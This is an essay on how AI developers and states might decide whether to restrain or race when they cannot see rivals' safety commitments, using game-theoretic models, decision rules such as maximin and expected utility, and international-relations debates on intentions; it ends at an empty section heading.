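# Strategic Restraint under Uncertainty about Rivals' Safety Commitments

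## What a cautious actor does not know about its rival

Strategic restraint means choosing to slow down, test more or pause in a contest where the other side may not do the same. Political scientists developed much of the vocabulary for it during the Cold War to discuss weapons, and economists and philosophers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. In both settings, a government or company may believe a technology needs more time than a race allows, and may be willing to take that time if its rival does too, but often it can't find out whether the rival is doing so.

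Two AI developers of roughly equal strength might each slow down if it knew the other was doing so. Even if each has published a safety commitment, meaning a public statement of what it will or won't do for the sake of safety, neither can inspect the other's data centres, read its internal test results or sit in on its decisions about when to start the next big training run. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing AI firms that appeared amid the 2026 calls to slow AI development, one obstacle to a slower pace is that each firm may expect its rival to press ahead. Two firms that both want to slow down can therefore reason their way into racing, even if neither is reckless. The rest of the subject depends on whether that reasoning is sound, and an actor that can't see its rival really has to plan for the worst rival imaginable.

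### Aims, capability and conduct

A developer may not know its rival's aims, capability or present conduct. The rival's aims are what it wants and fears, including how much it values coming first, what it would lose by delaying, and how likely it thinks a disaster is. Its capability is what it could do if it tried, which depends on its chips, staff, money and unpublished research. Its present conduct is what it is doing this month.

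A rival's conduct can reveal little about its aims. Suppose the rival has released nothing for half a year. It may be holding back out of caution, or it may be short of chips and going as fast as it can. It may also have a much stronger model that only its own staff use. An inspector who established that no large training run was under way would know what the rival was doing but little more than before about its aims.

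Game theorists divide these unknowns into two kinds. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) says players have "incomplete information" when they don't fully know the rules of their game, including each other's preferences and resources, and "imperfect information" when they know the rules but haven't seen all the earlier moves. Uncertainty about a rival's aims and capability is therefore incomplete information, while uncertainty about its present conduct is imperfect information. Harsanyi illustrates uncertainty about capability with a military example in which one side doesn't know how many firearms of a given quality the other side has. This can be described as not knowing how much damage the enemy would do by firing half its guns, or as not knowing whether the enemy could fire a thousand guns at all. Harsanyi showed that both descriptions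 reduce to uncertainty about payoffs. A developer that can't tell how much computing power its rival could put into a sprint faces the same kind of uncertainty.

Even an actor that knew its rival's current aims, capability and conduct could not be sure how the rival would behave next year. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when states manage to cooperate with no government above them, and observed that leaders who sincerely favour the present arrangement "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". People change their minds, new leaders arrive, and opportunities arise that nobody foresaw when making the promise. Similarly, a company may appoint a new chief executive or make a breakthrough that suddenly puts the lead within reach. Jervis thought that inspection could ease this worry. Inspectors can't certify future intentions, but they can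 give warning, and a state that expects warning can risk cooperating for now. He made a similar case for dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side sees whether the other has kept its part before much is at stake.

### Types and beliefs

A developer's choice depends on what it thinks its rival wants. The rival's choice depends in the same way on what it thinks the developer wants, so the developer also has to consider what the rival thinks about it, then what the rival believes the developer thinks, and so on without end. Harsanyi believed this regress was the main reason the theory of games of incomplete information had made so little progress.

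Harsanyi's solution was to imagine a lottery, held before play begins, that assigns each player a type, meaning its private aims, costs and view of the risk. In his own example, a price war between two firms, a type covers a firm's production costs, its financial resources and how much it knows about its competitor. Each player sees only its own type, but both know the lottery's odds. From its type and the odds, a player can work out how likely each type of rival is and what a rival of each type would conclude about it. A single probability distribution therefore replaces the endless series of guesses about each other's guesses. Uncertainty about the rules of the game becomes uncertainty about an early move in it, the lottery draw, which each player saw only in part.

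In a hypothetical case, each developer is either cautious, meaning it restrains if it is confident enough that its rival will, or a committed racer, meaning it keeps racing whatever its rival does. The lottery makes both developers cautious with probability 0.5, both committed racers with probability 0.1, and only the first or only the second cautious with probability 0.2 each. A developer therefore has a 0.7 chance of being cautious, and one that learns it is cautious puts the chance that its rival is too at 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. A committed racer puts the chance of a cautious rival at 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. The two types start from the same odds but reach different beliefs because, in this case, a developer's own caution is weak evidence that its rival is cautious too (perhaps both have read the same research).

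A strategy in such a game has an instruction for every type, for instance "restrain if cautious, race if a committed racer". In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type does as well as it can on average by following its instruction, given its beliefs and the other player's strategy.

The assumption that both players know the same odds is the weak point. Two firms in the same city might roughly agree on how common committed racers are in their industry, but two governments that get their information from rival intelligence services are less likely to agree. Harsanyi extended the theory to players whose probabilities fit no common lottery, and *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes a continuing controversy over how his equilibrium relates to ordinary subjective probability. An actor can drop the shared lottery and keep the more basic idea of treating its rival as a range of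 possible types and asking how each of its own options would fare against each type.

### The security dilemma

In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz argued that groups living side by side with no authority over them must each see to their own safety, and that they do so by acquiring power. The others can't be sure what the power is for, so they feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which alarms the first group in turn. Jervis gave the example of the British navy. Britain needed it to keep its shipping lanes open, but it threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever Britain intended. He thought the dilemma was strongest when leaders didn't understand it. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, the American Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless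 it was planning aggression. A government this sure that its peaceful purpose is obvious will take any countermove as proof of hostility.

Scholars disagree about how often the security dilemma prevents restraint. For Jervis it depends on circumstances, above all on how badly a state would suffer if it cooperated and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. He pointed to the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead and advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, restraint between governments will be rare. His claim is about great powers, though, and Herz traced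 the dilemma to the absence of a common authority. Two companies under the same legislature have such an authority, and it can pass a law that binds them both at once.

### A worked example

Whether ignorance about the rival matters depends on the payoffs, as a small example shows. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Only their order and the point at which it changes are important.

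Two developers each choose to restrain or to race. If both restrain, there is no disaster and each gets 10. If one or both race, a disaster happens with the same probability *d* and leaves both with 0. If there is no disaster, a developer that raced alone gets 12 and its restrained rival gets 2.5, while two racers get 5 each. When anyone races, each developer's expected payoff is therefore its no-disaster payoff multiplied by 1 − *d*.

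| Outcome for one developer | Without disaster | On average | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 12 | 12(1 − *d*) | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Both race | 5 | 5(1 − *d*) | 4.5 | 3 |
| It is left behind | 2.5 | 2.5(1 − *d*) | 2.25 | 1.5 |

When *d* = 0.1, a developer gets 10.8 from racing and 10 from restraint if its rival restrains, and 4.5 from racing and 2.25 from restraint if its rival races. Racing is better in both cases, but both developers would prefer 10 each to 4.5 each, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, the expected advantage of racing is 0.8*p* + 2.25(1 − *p*). This is positive for every *p* from 0 to 1, so a developer would race whatever it believed or learned about its rival's choice.

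At *d* = 0.4, racing against a restrained rival yields only 7.2, so a developer does better to restrain and get 10. If the rival races, racing is still better, yielding 3 instead of 1.5. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who all prefer stag but can catch one only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can run off after a rabbit. Jervis noted that a hunter might still expect another to leave because the other man may not understand the situation, may not be able to control himself when he sees a rabbit, or may doubt a third member of the party. A developer's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to restrain. The trust threshold is the lowest probability of a restrained rival at which restraint is the better choice.

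The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when racing alone is no longer worth more than mutual restraint. The threshold is *d* = 1/6, or about 17%, where 12(1 − *d*) = 10.

Much of the argument about an AI race is over whether racing alone is better for an actor than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. They stress that only the ordering matters, and they reject the case because they think it understates the dangers of a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) ranks mutual restraint above racing alone for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities across the board. Its payoffs, read the way its text requires, are 10 each for mutual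 restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone.

The same paper gives an example in which a state's decision depends on its beliefs about its rival. The state cares only about its survival. It estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it abstains, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds. If the second estimate fell below 10% and nothing else changed, the state would abstain.

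*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a comparable switch by varying how bad a loss of control would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. In its model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and a race carries a fixed 15% risk of catastrophe. When the harm from losing control is small and the states are close to level, both race. With greater harm the game becomes one of trust, and with greater harm still, each side pauses whatever the other does. The paper is a preprint, and the 15% is a reading of expert surveys that Roussel and colleagues treat with caution. But the logic carries over to the example above. With *d* at 0.15 and disaster scored at 0, racing alone is worth 10.2, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If disaster is scored at −2 instead, racing alone is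 worth only 9.9.

In the example, a developer should never hold back against a racing rival, because the example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. A small added danger would not change this result. If the chance of disaster is 40% with one racer, it would have to exceed 70% with two before being left behind, with a payoff of 1.5, was better than racing.

A planner can also misidentify the game by leaving out a possible outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. Building looked like the better choice because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. The memorandum omitted the case in which neither country built.

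In the example, developers of different types fill in the table differently. A rival that puts *d* at 0.1 will race whatever anyone else does. So will one that accepts 0.4 but values sole victory at 20 instead of 12, because 20 × 0.6 is 12, which is more than 10. Neither needs to be malicious to be a committed racer. A developer's beliefs about its rival's beliefs can do as much damage. Suppose both developers put *d* at 0.4, but each is convinced that the other puts it at 0.1. Each then expects the other to race, and it is better to race against a racer, so both race. They get 3 each instead of the 10 they could have had, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it judged its rival correctly.

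## Does not knowing mean planning for the worst?

When a race carries a 40% chance of disaster, a developer in the payoff example does best to match its rival, but it has to choose before it knows what the rival will do. Its choice then depends on the rule it uses for deciding under uncertainty. A rule that assumes the worst leads it to race, but other rules lead it to hold back with the same numbers.

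### Three rules and a threshold

Maximin is the rule of choosing the act whose worst result is least bad. In the example, the worst result of restraint is 1.5 and the worst result of racing is 3, so a developer that follows maximin races. It would still race if the value of mutual restraint were 10,000 instead of 10, because only the worst results affect the choice.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage put forward in 1954, is the rule of choosing the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of an act is the gap between what it yields and what the best act would have yielded against the same rival. Racing against a restrained rival yields 7.2 when restraint would have yielded 10, a regret of 2.8. Restraint against a racing rival yields 1.5 when racing would have yielded 3, a regret of 1.5. A developer following this rule therefore restrains. Neither minimax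 regret nor planning for the worst case uses an estimate of how likely the rival is to race, yet they lead to different choices.

Expected utility brings the estimate in. The developer multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the results for each act and picks the act with the larger total. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Let *G* be what the developer gains by matching a restrained rival instead of racing past it, here 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, and let *L* be what it loses by restraining against a racer, here 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *pG* ≥ (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

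*p* ≥ *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, and at *d* = 0.4 it is 1.5/4.3, or about 0.35. A developer that sees only a 40% chance that its rival will show restraint therefore still does better on average by restraining.

| Chance of disaster, *d* | *G* | *L* | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
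| 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 1 | 0.16 |

The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. Two advisers who agree that the rival is 60% likely to restrain itself will give opposite advice if one puts *d* at 0.2 and the other at 0.4, and they may well mistake their disagreement about the danger for one about the rival.

Jervis gave the same conditions in words. He expected more cooperation when being exploited does little harm, exploiting others brings little gain, mutual cooperation is worth a lot, mutual competition is harmful, and each side expects the other to cooperate. The harm from mutual competition is the least obvious of these in the formula. A worse result from a mutual race makes *L* smaller, because a restrained developer then has less to lose by not racing.

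Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, but each leads to the same choice as assuming a particular value of *p*. Both acts have lower payoffs against a racer, so a developer that follows maximin chooses as if *p* were 0. A developer that follows minimax regret restrains when *G* is larger than *L*, which is when the threshold is below one half, so it chooses as if *p* were 0.5. At *d* = 0.3, this developer would race.

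The chance that the rival will restrain, *p*, is easy to overestimate, because even a cautious rival races if it doubts the developer enough. The cautious developer in the earlier lottery example gave its rival a 71% chance of being cautious too, so *p* could be at most 71%.

### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The best-known attack on maximin comes from a dispute about justice. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people choosing principles for their society, without knowing what place they would have in it, would judge each possible society by its worst-off member. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that nobody could live by a rule that judges choices only by their worst outcome, since it would rule out even crossing a street. Suppose someone in New York can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but would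 have to fly to Chicago to take it. Because dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, a person who follows maximin has to stay in New York, however safe the plane and however wonderful the Chicago job.

Harsanyi traced this problem with maximin to a failure of continuity. As the chance of a crash approaches zero, flying should eventually become the better choice, but under maximin it never does. The developer faces a similar problem if the chance of disaster from a race rises to 99%. Mutual restraint is still worth 10, but racing against a racer is now worth 0.05 and being left behind 0.025. A developer that follows maximin races, giving up its chance of 10 to gain 0.025 in the worst case, even though the trust threshold has fallen to about a quarter of one per cent.

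Harsanyi agreed with Rawls that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but thought this happened only where it gave roughly the same results as expected utility. In the example at *d* = 0.4, the two rules agree when *p* is below 0.35, and just above 0.35 a developer loses almost nothing by following maximin. The loss grows as the rival becomes more trustworthy. At *p* = 0.9, restraint is worth 9.15 on average and racing 6.78.

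The objection seems decisive against maximin as a general rule. It is less clear that it shows planners should maximize expected utility instead, because Harsanyi's traveller has a good idea of the odds from airlines' crash records. A planner could agree that the traveller should fly and still object that nobody has comparable records of rivals' secret decisions.

### When the probability is itself uncertain

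There have been too few AI races to estimate how often the other side holds back, and an analyst who puts *p* at 0.6 may have little reason to prefer that to 0.4 or 0.8. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty with no single well-founded probability. In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald thought a worst-case rule was generally reasonable under ambiguity. A later rule keeps some of Wald's caution without treating every probability as equally plausible.

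*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but the mix in urn B is unknown. A person wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this, because anyone who thought it was below 50% would have to think red was above 50%, and should then prefer betting on red from urn B to betting on urn A.

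In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, such a person has a set of probabilities in mind. The person finds the lowest expected utility each act could have under those probabilities, then chooses the act for which that figure is highest. If the chance of drawing black from urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either black or red has, at worst, a 30% chance of winning $100, so the person prefers the 50% chance from urn A.

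Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if following this rule. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who likes two acts equally likes a mixture of them at least as much. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from urn B gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, so the mixture works as a hedge. Another condition is a weaker form of expected utility theory's assumption that mixing any third act into two options never reverses a person's preference between them. The full assumption leaves no room for hedging, so Gilboa and Schmeidler required it only when the third act has the same result in every case.

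Suppose a developer knows only that the chance of a restrained rival lies between 0.4 and 0.9, with *d* back at 0.4. Both acts do worst at the lowest probability. At 0.4, restraint is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 4.9 and racing is worth 0.4 × 7.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.68, so the developer restrains. If the range is 0.3 to 0.9, restraint is worth 4.05 and racing 4.26, so the developer races. The top of the range doesn't affect either choice. Hedging doesn't help as it did with the urn, because a racing rival lowers the value of both acts.

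This rule is pessimistic, but it doesn't set *p* to zero. A developer that follows it races only if it can't rule out probabilities below 0.35, and the rule reduces to plain maximin only if the developer can't rule out zero. A developer can be unable to settle on one probability and still have enough evidence to exclude some. A planner who wants to assume the worst has to explain why the evidence doesn't rule out the lowest probabilities.

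But the theorem doesn't settle how wide the range should be. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the set from a person's preferences, so a wide set may reflect either thin evidence or a strong dislike of ambiguity. Narrow ranges may be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, found that they share biases widespread among the general public, despite strong incentives to assess uncertainty accurately. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. Given this tendency to overconfidence, if an official offers 0.4 to 0.9, an accurate range might reach below 0.35.

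Overconfidence should count against a hawkish official too, but under this rule it doesn't. Suppose an official puts the chance that the rival is restrained between 0 and 0.1, and training persuades them to widen the range to between 0 and 0.5. The lowest probability is still 0, so the advice is still to race. Under this rule, admitting more uncertainty about the rival can change the advice from restraint to racing, but never the reverse. That seems a defect, since the official has just learned that trusting the rival was less foolish than it looked.

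Uncertainty about the technology favours restraint instead. The calculations so far set *d* at exactly 0.4, but nobody knows it that precisely. If *d* could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and *p* anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, the worst case for both acts combines the highest *d* with the lowest *p*. Restraint is then worth 3.7 and racing 2.84, so planning for the worst now leads to restraint, although the same range for *p* led to racing when *d* was fixed at 0.4. A planner who is pessimistic about the rival but takes a middling estimate of the technology needs a reason for treating the two differently.

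### What the worst case is

The first maximin calculation also mixed two methods. It averaged over whether disaster would happen, using a probability of 0.4, but assumed the worst about what the rival might do. That could be defended if the risk of disaster were much better understood than the rival, but for AI the available figures come largely from surveys of expert opinion. A consistent maximin planner would not assign a probability to disaster either. The table would then have a column for each combination of what the rival does and whether a race would be fatal.

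| The developer | Rival restrains, race would be fatal | Rival restrains, race would be safe | Rival races, race is fatal | Rival races, race is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Races | 0 | 12 | 0 | 5 |

Racing and restraint can now both end at 0, so maximin doesn't favour either. Rawls broke ties between societies by comparing their second-worst-off members, and a planner could likewise compare second-worst results. If the planner counts every column of the table, the second-worst result is another 0 for racing and 2.5 for restraint, which favours restraint. But if the planner counts each different result only once, the second-worst result is 5 for racing and 2.5 for restraint, which favours racing. The choice between restraint and a race for a dangerous technology shouldn't depend on how the planner counts results.

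Like maximin, minimax regret can let an outcome decide the matter regardless of how likely it is. In this table, the largest regret from racing is 10 and the largest from restraint is 2.5, so the rule favours restraint. It does so whatever the chance of disaster, since the table no longer contains *d*. Even at *d* = 0.1, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that minimised regret over these columns would restrain. An advocate of restraint who relied on this rule would be making the mistake Harsanyi found in maximin.

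How a planner ranks the terrible outcomes matters even more. Someone who thinks rule by a rival would be worse than a disaster that ruins everyone might score being left behind at −5 instead of 2.5. The worst result of restraint is then −5 and the worst result of racing is 0, so maximin favours racing again. People who say that prudence requires planning for the worst usually already assume that losing is the worst outcome.

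### A rival that would lose too

Hardly anyone objects to maximin in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, as when two people play poker for a fixed pot. A self-interested opponent will do whatever leaves the player worst off, so the worst case is the one to expect. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite zero-sum game between two players who may randomise their moves, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest to which the other can hold it. A player who follows maximin therefore does as well as it can against a competent opponent, without having to guess at the opponent's character.

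If the developer restrains, a rival with the same payoffs gets 10 by restraining and 7.2 by racing, so it would have to give up 2.8 to push the developer down from 10 to 1.5. Such a rival might race by mistake or out of fear that the developer is racing, but it has no reason to race just to bring about the developer's worst case.

A rival that cared only about its lead would come closer to a zero-sum opponent, because its payoff would be what it gets minus what the developer gets. Racing alone would put it ahead by 9.5 if there were no disaster, or by 5.7 on average at *d* = 0.4, and if both sides did the same, the result would be a draw worth 0. Racing would then be its better choice whatever the developer did. But this rival would also count a disaster that ruined both sides as a draw, no worse than years of safe and profitable restraint by both. Some leaders may think that way, but it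 would be a strange default assumption about a company with shareholders or a government with cities to protect.

Committed racers aren't necessarily zero-sum opponents. The possibility of meeting a committed racer is a reason to lower *p* by as much as the evidence warrants.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

Rawls reserved maximin for unusual choices, in which people have no good basis for estimating probabilities, care little about anything above the minimum they can secure, and have other options that could lead to results they could not accept. A state that fears conquest may face such a choice. Averages are a good guide for someone who makes many similar choices and can make up for a bad result later, but a conquered state cannot recover. Harsanyi's comparison with crossing the street can therefore seem glib when applied to a state in that position.

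A planner using expected utility can allow for this by giving the irreversible loss a much worse score. Suppose the planner thinks permanent subjection to a rival is far worse than a shared disaster, and scores being left behind at −20 while disaster stays at 0. At *d* = 0.4, being left behind is then worth −12 on average, *L* rises to 15 and the trust threshold to 0.84. Many rivals would fail to meet that threshold, but a developer with good grounds for putting *p* at 0.9 should still show restraint.

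Maximin runs into difficulty because a race can also end in an irreversible loss. An actor that cares only about avoiding such losses gives 0 to disaster and to being left behind, and 1 to everything else, including a mutual race that both sides survive. Racing is then worth 1 − *d* whatever the rival does, while restraint is worth 1 if the rival restrains itself and 0 if it races. So *G* is *d*, *L* is 1 − *d*, and the trust threshold is 1 − *d*. This actor should restrain itself when the chance that its rival races is no greater than the chance that a race ends in disaster. The state in the earlier example that cared only about its survival was making this comparison.

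Even an actor that cares only about survival therefore has to ask how likely its rival is to race. The defence of maximin works where the act that looks cautious secures a tolerable minimum. A state may secure one by building a fortress, but a developer can't do so by joining a race that has a 40% chance of destroying its own project and everyone else's.

### Whether intentions can be known

Political scientists have argued over a similar question for decades. Neorealists, who follow Kenneth Waltz in explaining world politics by the lack of any authority above states, picture every state as permanently on guard. In *Dueling Realisms*, Brooks (1997) argued that neorealism's explanations depend mostly on the assumption that states respond to the mere possibility of attack. In a rival school that Brooks named postclassical realism, states respond to the probability of attack, which varies with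 technology, geography and economic pressures. If two states with no government over them each think an attack very unlikely, they have no obvious reason to match each other's every weapon. Brooks suggested that neorealism, as a theory of decision, came close to minimax, which is maximin stated in terms of losses.

Brooks found three neorealist reasons for planning by possibility rather than probability. The first is that war can kill on an enormous scale and even destroy the state. This concerns the size of *L*, which can raise the trust threshold a long way without making probability irrelevant. The second, in John Mearsheimer's words, is that intentions are "impossible to divine with 100 percent certainty". But a threshold of 0.35 or even 0.83 doesn't require certainty. In the payoff example, a developer would have to be certain of its rival only at *d* = 1/6, the boundary with the prisoner's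 dilemma. The third is that a state's own defences are the only true assurance it has. This is more convincing for armies than for a technology whose development endangers the state developing it.

Brooks also considered a psychological explanation, that people value cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to zero far more than cutting it from 20% to 10%. This may well explain why officials plan for the worst, but it doesn't justify the habit. Moreover, in the payoff example no amount of racing brings the risk to zero.

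States sometimes accept exposure. Brooks cited Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s as cases where a government favoured its economy over maximum protection from military rivals. Waltz accepted that states may do this but expected them to suffer for it. A neorealist could point out that Britain was soon at war with Germany and that Russia later invaded Ukraine. These outcomes show how large *L* can be, though they don't prove that the original estimates of *p* were wrong.

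Charles Glaser, whom Brooks placed on the probability side, has argued that a state seeking only security can sometimes do best by cooperating. Mearsheimer replied in *Security Studies* that Glaser's theory is normative and doesn't explain what states do. That would be a serious failing in a theory meant to predict how great powers behave, but it matters much less to an actor deciding how it should behave.

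The most detailed case for pessimism is Rosato's (2014) argument, in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour gives others a reliable basis for judging its intentions. His International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, sets out the reasons. Only a handful of people know a great power's real plans, and they can lie. Knowing a state's goals helps little, because a state that wants only security may still plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Weapons are no better as evidence, since delegates at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference couldn't separate offensive from defensive ones. States also have reason to disguise their intentions, as an aggressor benefits from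 looking peaceful and a peaceful state may want to look aggressive to deter others. Like Jervis, Rosato stressed that intentions can change.

Much of this seems right, and the point about goals applies directly to a cautious developer that races out of fear. But Rosato asks whether great powers can be confident about each other, and weak evidence can change a decision without making anyone confident. Suppose a developer starts with *p* at 0.25 and then learns something that is twice as likely to be true of a restrained rival as of a racing one. The odds of restraint rise from 1:3 to 2:3, so *p* becomes 0.4. The developer still thinks its rival is probably racing, but *p* is now above the threshold of 0.35, so it should restrain. At *d* = 0.2, the same evidence would leave *p* far below the threshold of 0.83.

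If racers can imitate every sign of restraint without giving anything up, those signs give a developer no reason to change its estimate of how likely a rival is to show restraint. Being unable to read a rival's intentions is not evidence that the rival is hostile. Rosato's argument that unknowable intentions make competition inevitable therefore needs either a low starting estimate or a high threshold for restraint. The threshold may be high among great powers that can conquer each other, so his argument is strongest as a claim about how much states have to lose.

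Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, examines the cases that optimists like best, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. It finds that in each case both sides were acutely uncertain about the other and competed for security as a result. That doesn't by itself show whether *p* was 0.2 or 0.8, because a state could be acutely uncertain on either side of its threshold.

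In Glaser, Kydd and colleagues' *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), four critics of Rosato argued that states can and do learn about each other. Glaser and Andrew Kydd had worked mainly on what states can infer from military choices and costly signals, Mark Haas on shared ideology and John Owen on liberal government. The threshold matters for their argument too, because states must learn enough to move *p* past it, and the stakes may make it very high.

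A state can also lower the threshold without learning anything about its rival. *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) discusses the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union essentially banned missile defences that would have threatened each other's ability to retaliate. A superpower that could still retaliate had less to lose from misjudging its rival, so *L* was smaller and restraint needed less trust. The essay also describes how states in a security dilemma can mistake a rival's fear for greed, which would lead a planner to set *p* too low.

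The hardest part of Rosato's case to answer is that intentions may change. In a 2026 exchange of letters in *International Security* about whether China's official statements reveal stable aims, one objection, excerpted by ChinaMed (2026), made a similar point that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities. But Rosato defines intentions as a state's plans for the use of force over the medium to long term, and few decisions about restraint require a forecast that long. A developer considering a six-month pause needs to estimate what its rival will do in those six months, and how far behind it would be if that estimate were wrong.

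## How a small doubt can set off a race

A rival's actions over the next six months depend partly on whether it trusts the developer. A developer that realises this may race because it fears the rival will race out of distrust, even if it is fairly sure that the rival wants restraint. These fears sometimes fade, but they can also reinforce each other until everyone is racing.

### Schelling's burglar

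The economist Thomas Schelling took up the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may only want to leave, and the man may be happy to let him. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, the man may think that the burglar thinks so, and each then has a reason to shoot first. Schelling suspected that a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself could grow through this loop, a "multiplier" effect, as he called it. He wanted to know whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their situation.

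In his first model, a small doubt couldn't set off a race. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some probability of attacking irrationally, and both sides know both probabilities. If these are 20% each, two sides that try to keep the peace can expect 0.64 each, while a side that attacks can expect only 0.4, so both try to keep the peace. At 80% the figures are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. They switch at 50%, with no gradual build-up before it. Below that point, the danger of an irrational attack isn't enough to make either side strike first, and since both sides know this, they have nothing more to fear.

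Schelling restored the multiplier effect in his model by adding fallible warning systems. A radar crew told to miss fewer bombers will mistake more seagulls for bombers. A side that feels threatened accepts more false alarms, so it is more likely to attack by mistake, and this makes the other side feel more threatened.

### A game with private costs

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) produced the multiplier in a model without accidents. Jervis had thought arms spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them, and it is indeed hard to see why two players who both know they are in an assurance game can't both hold back. Baliga and Sjöström assumed that the players are rational but don't know each other's payoffs.

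Two players choose at the same time whether to arm. Each player's cost of arming, *c*, is its type, which only that player knows. The cost may be money or the leader's reluctance to give up other goals. A private benefit from arming, such as prestige, has the same effect as a lower cost. A player gains μ if it alone arms and loses *h* if only its rival arms.

| The player | Rival arms | Rival restrains |
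|---|---|---|
| Arms | −*c* | μ − *c* |
| Restrains | −*h* | 0 |

Baliga and Sjöström assume that *h* is larger than the highest possible arming cost, so every type would rather arm than be unarmed against an armed rival. A type whose cost is below μ is a committed racer, meaning it arms whatever its rival does. Every other type likes mutual restraint best. The two players' costs are drawn independently from the same distribution, which both know, and μ is small, so committed racers are rare.

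There is always an equilibrium in which everyone arms, because arming is the best reply to a rival that is sure to arm. Whether there is also an equilibrium with some restraint depends on the distribution of costs. Take a type with cost *c* that expects every type with a lower cost to arm. Let *F*(*c*) be the proportion of types with costs below *c*, and so the chance that this player meets an armed rival. Its advantage from arming is then

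*F*(*c*)*h* + (1 − *F*(*c*))μ − *c*.

Restraint is possible only if this expression falls to zero at some cost, because otherwise each type that arms gives the type with the next higher cost a reason to arm too. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that *F*(*c*)*h* is at least as large as *c* at every cost. When it holds, the expression is positive for any μ above zero, however small, and they proved that universal arming is the only equilibrium. When it fails, an equilibrium with some restraint exists if μ is small enough.

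### From 5% to everyone

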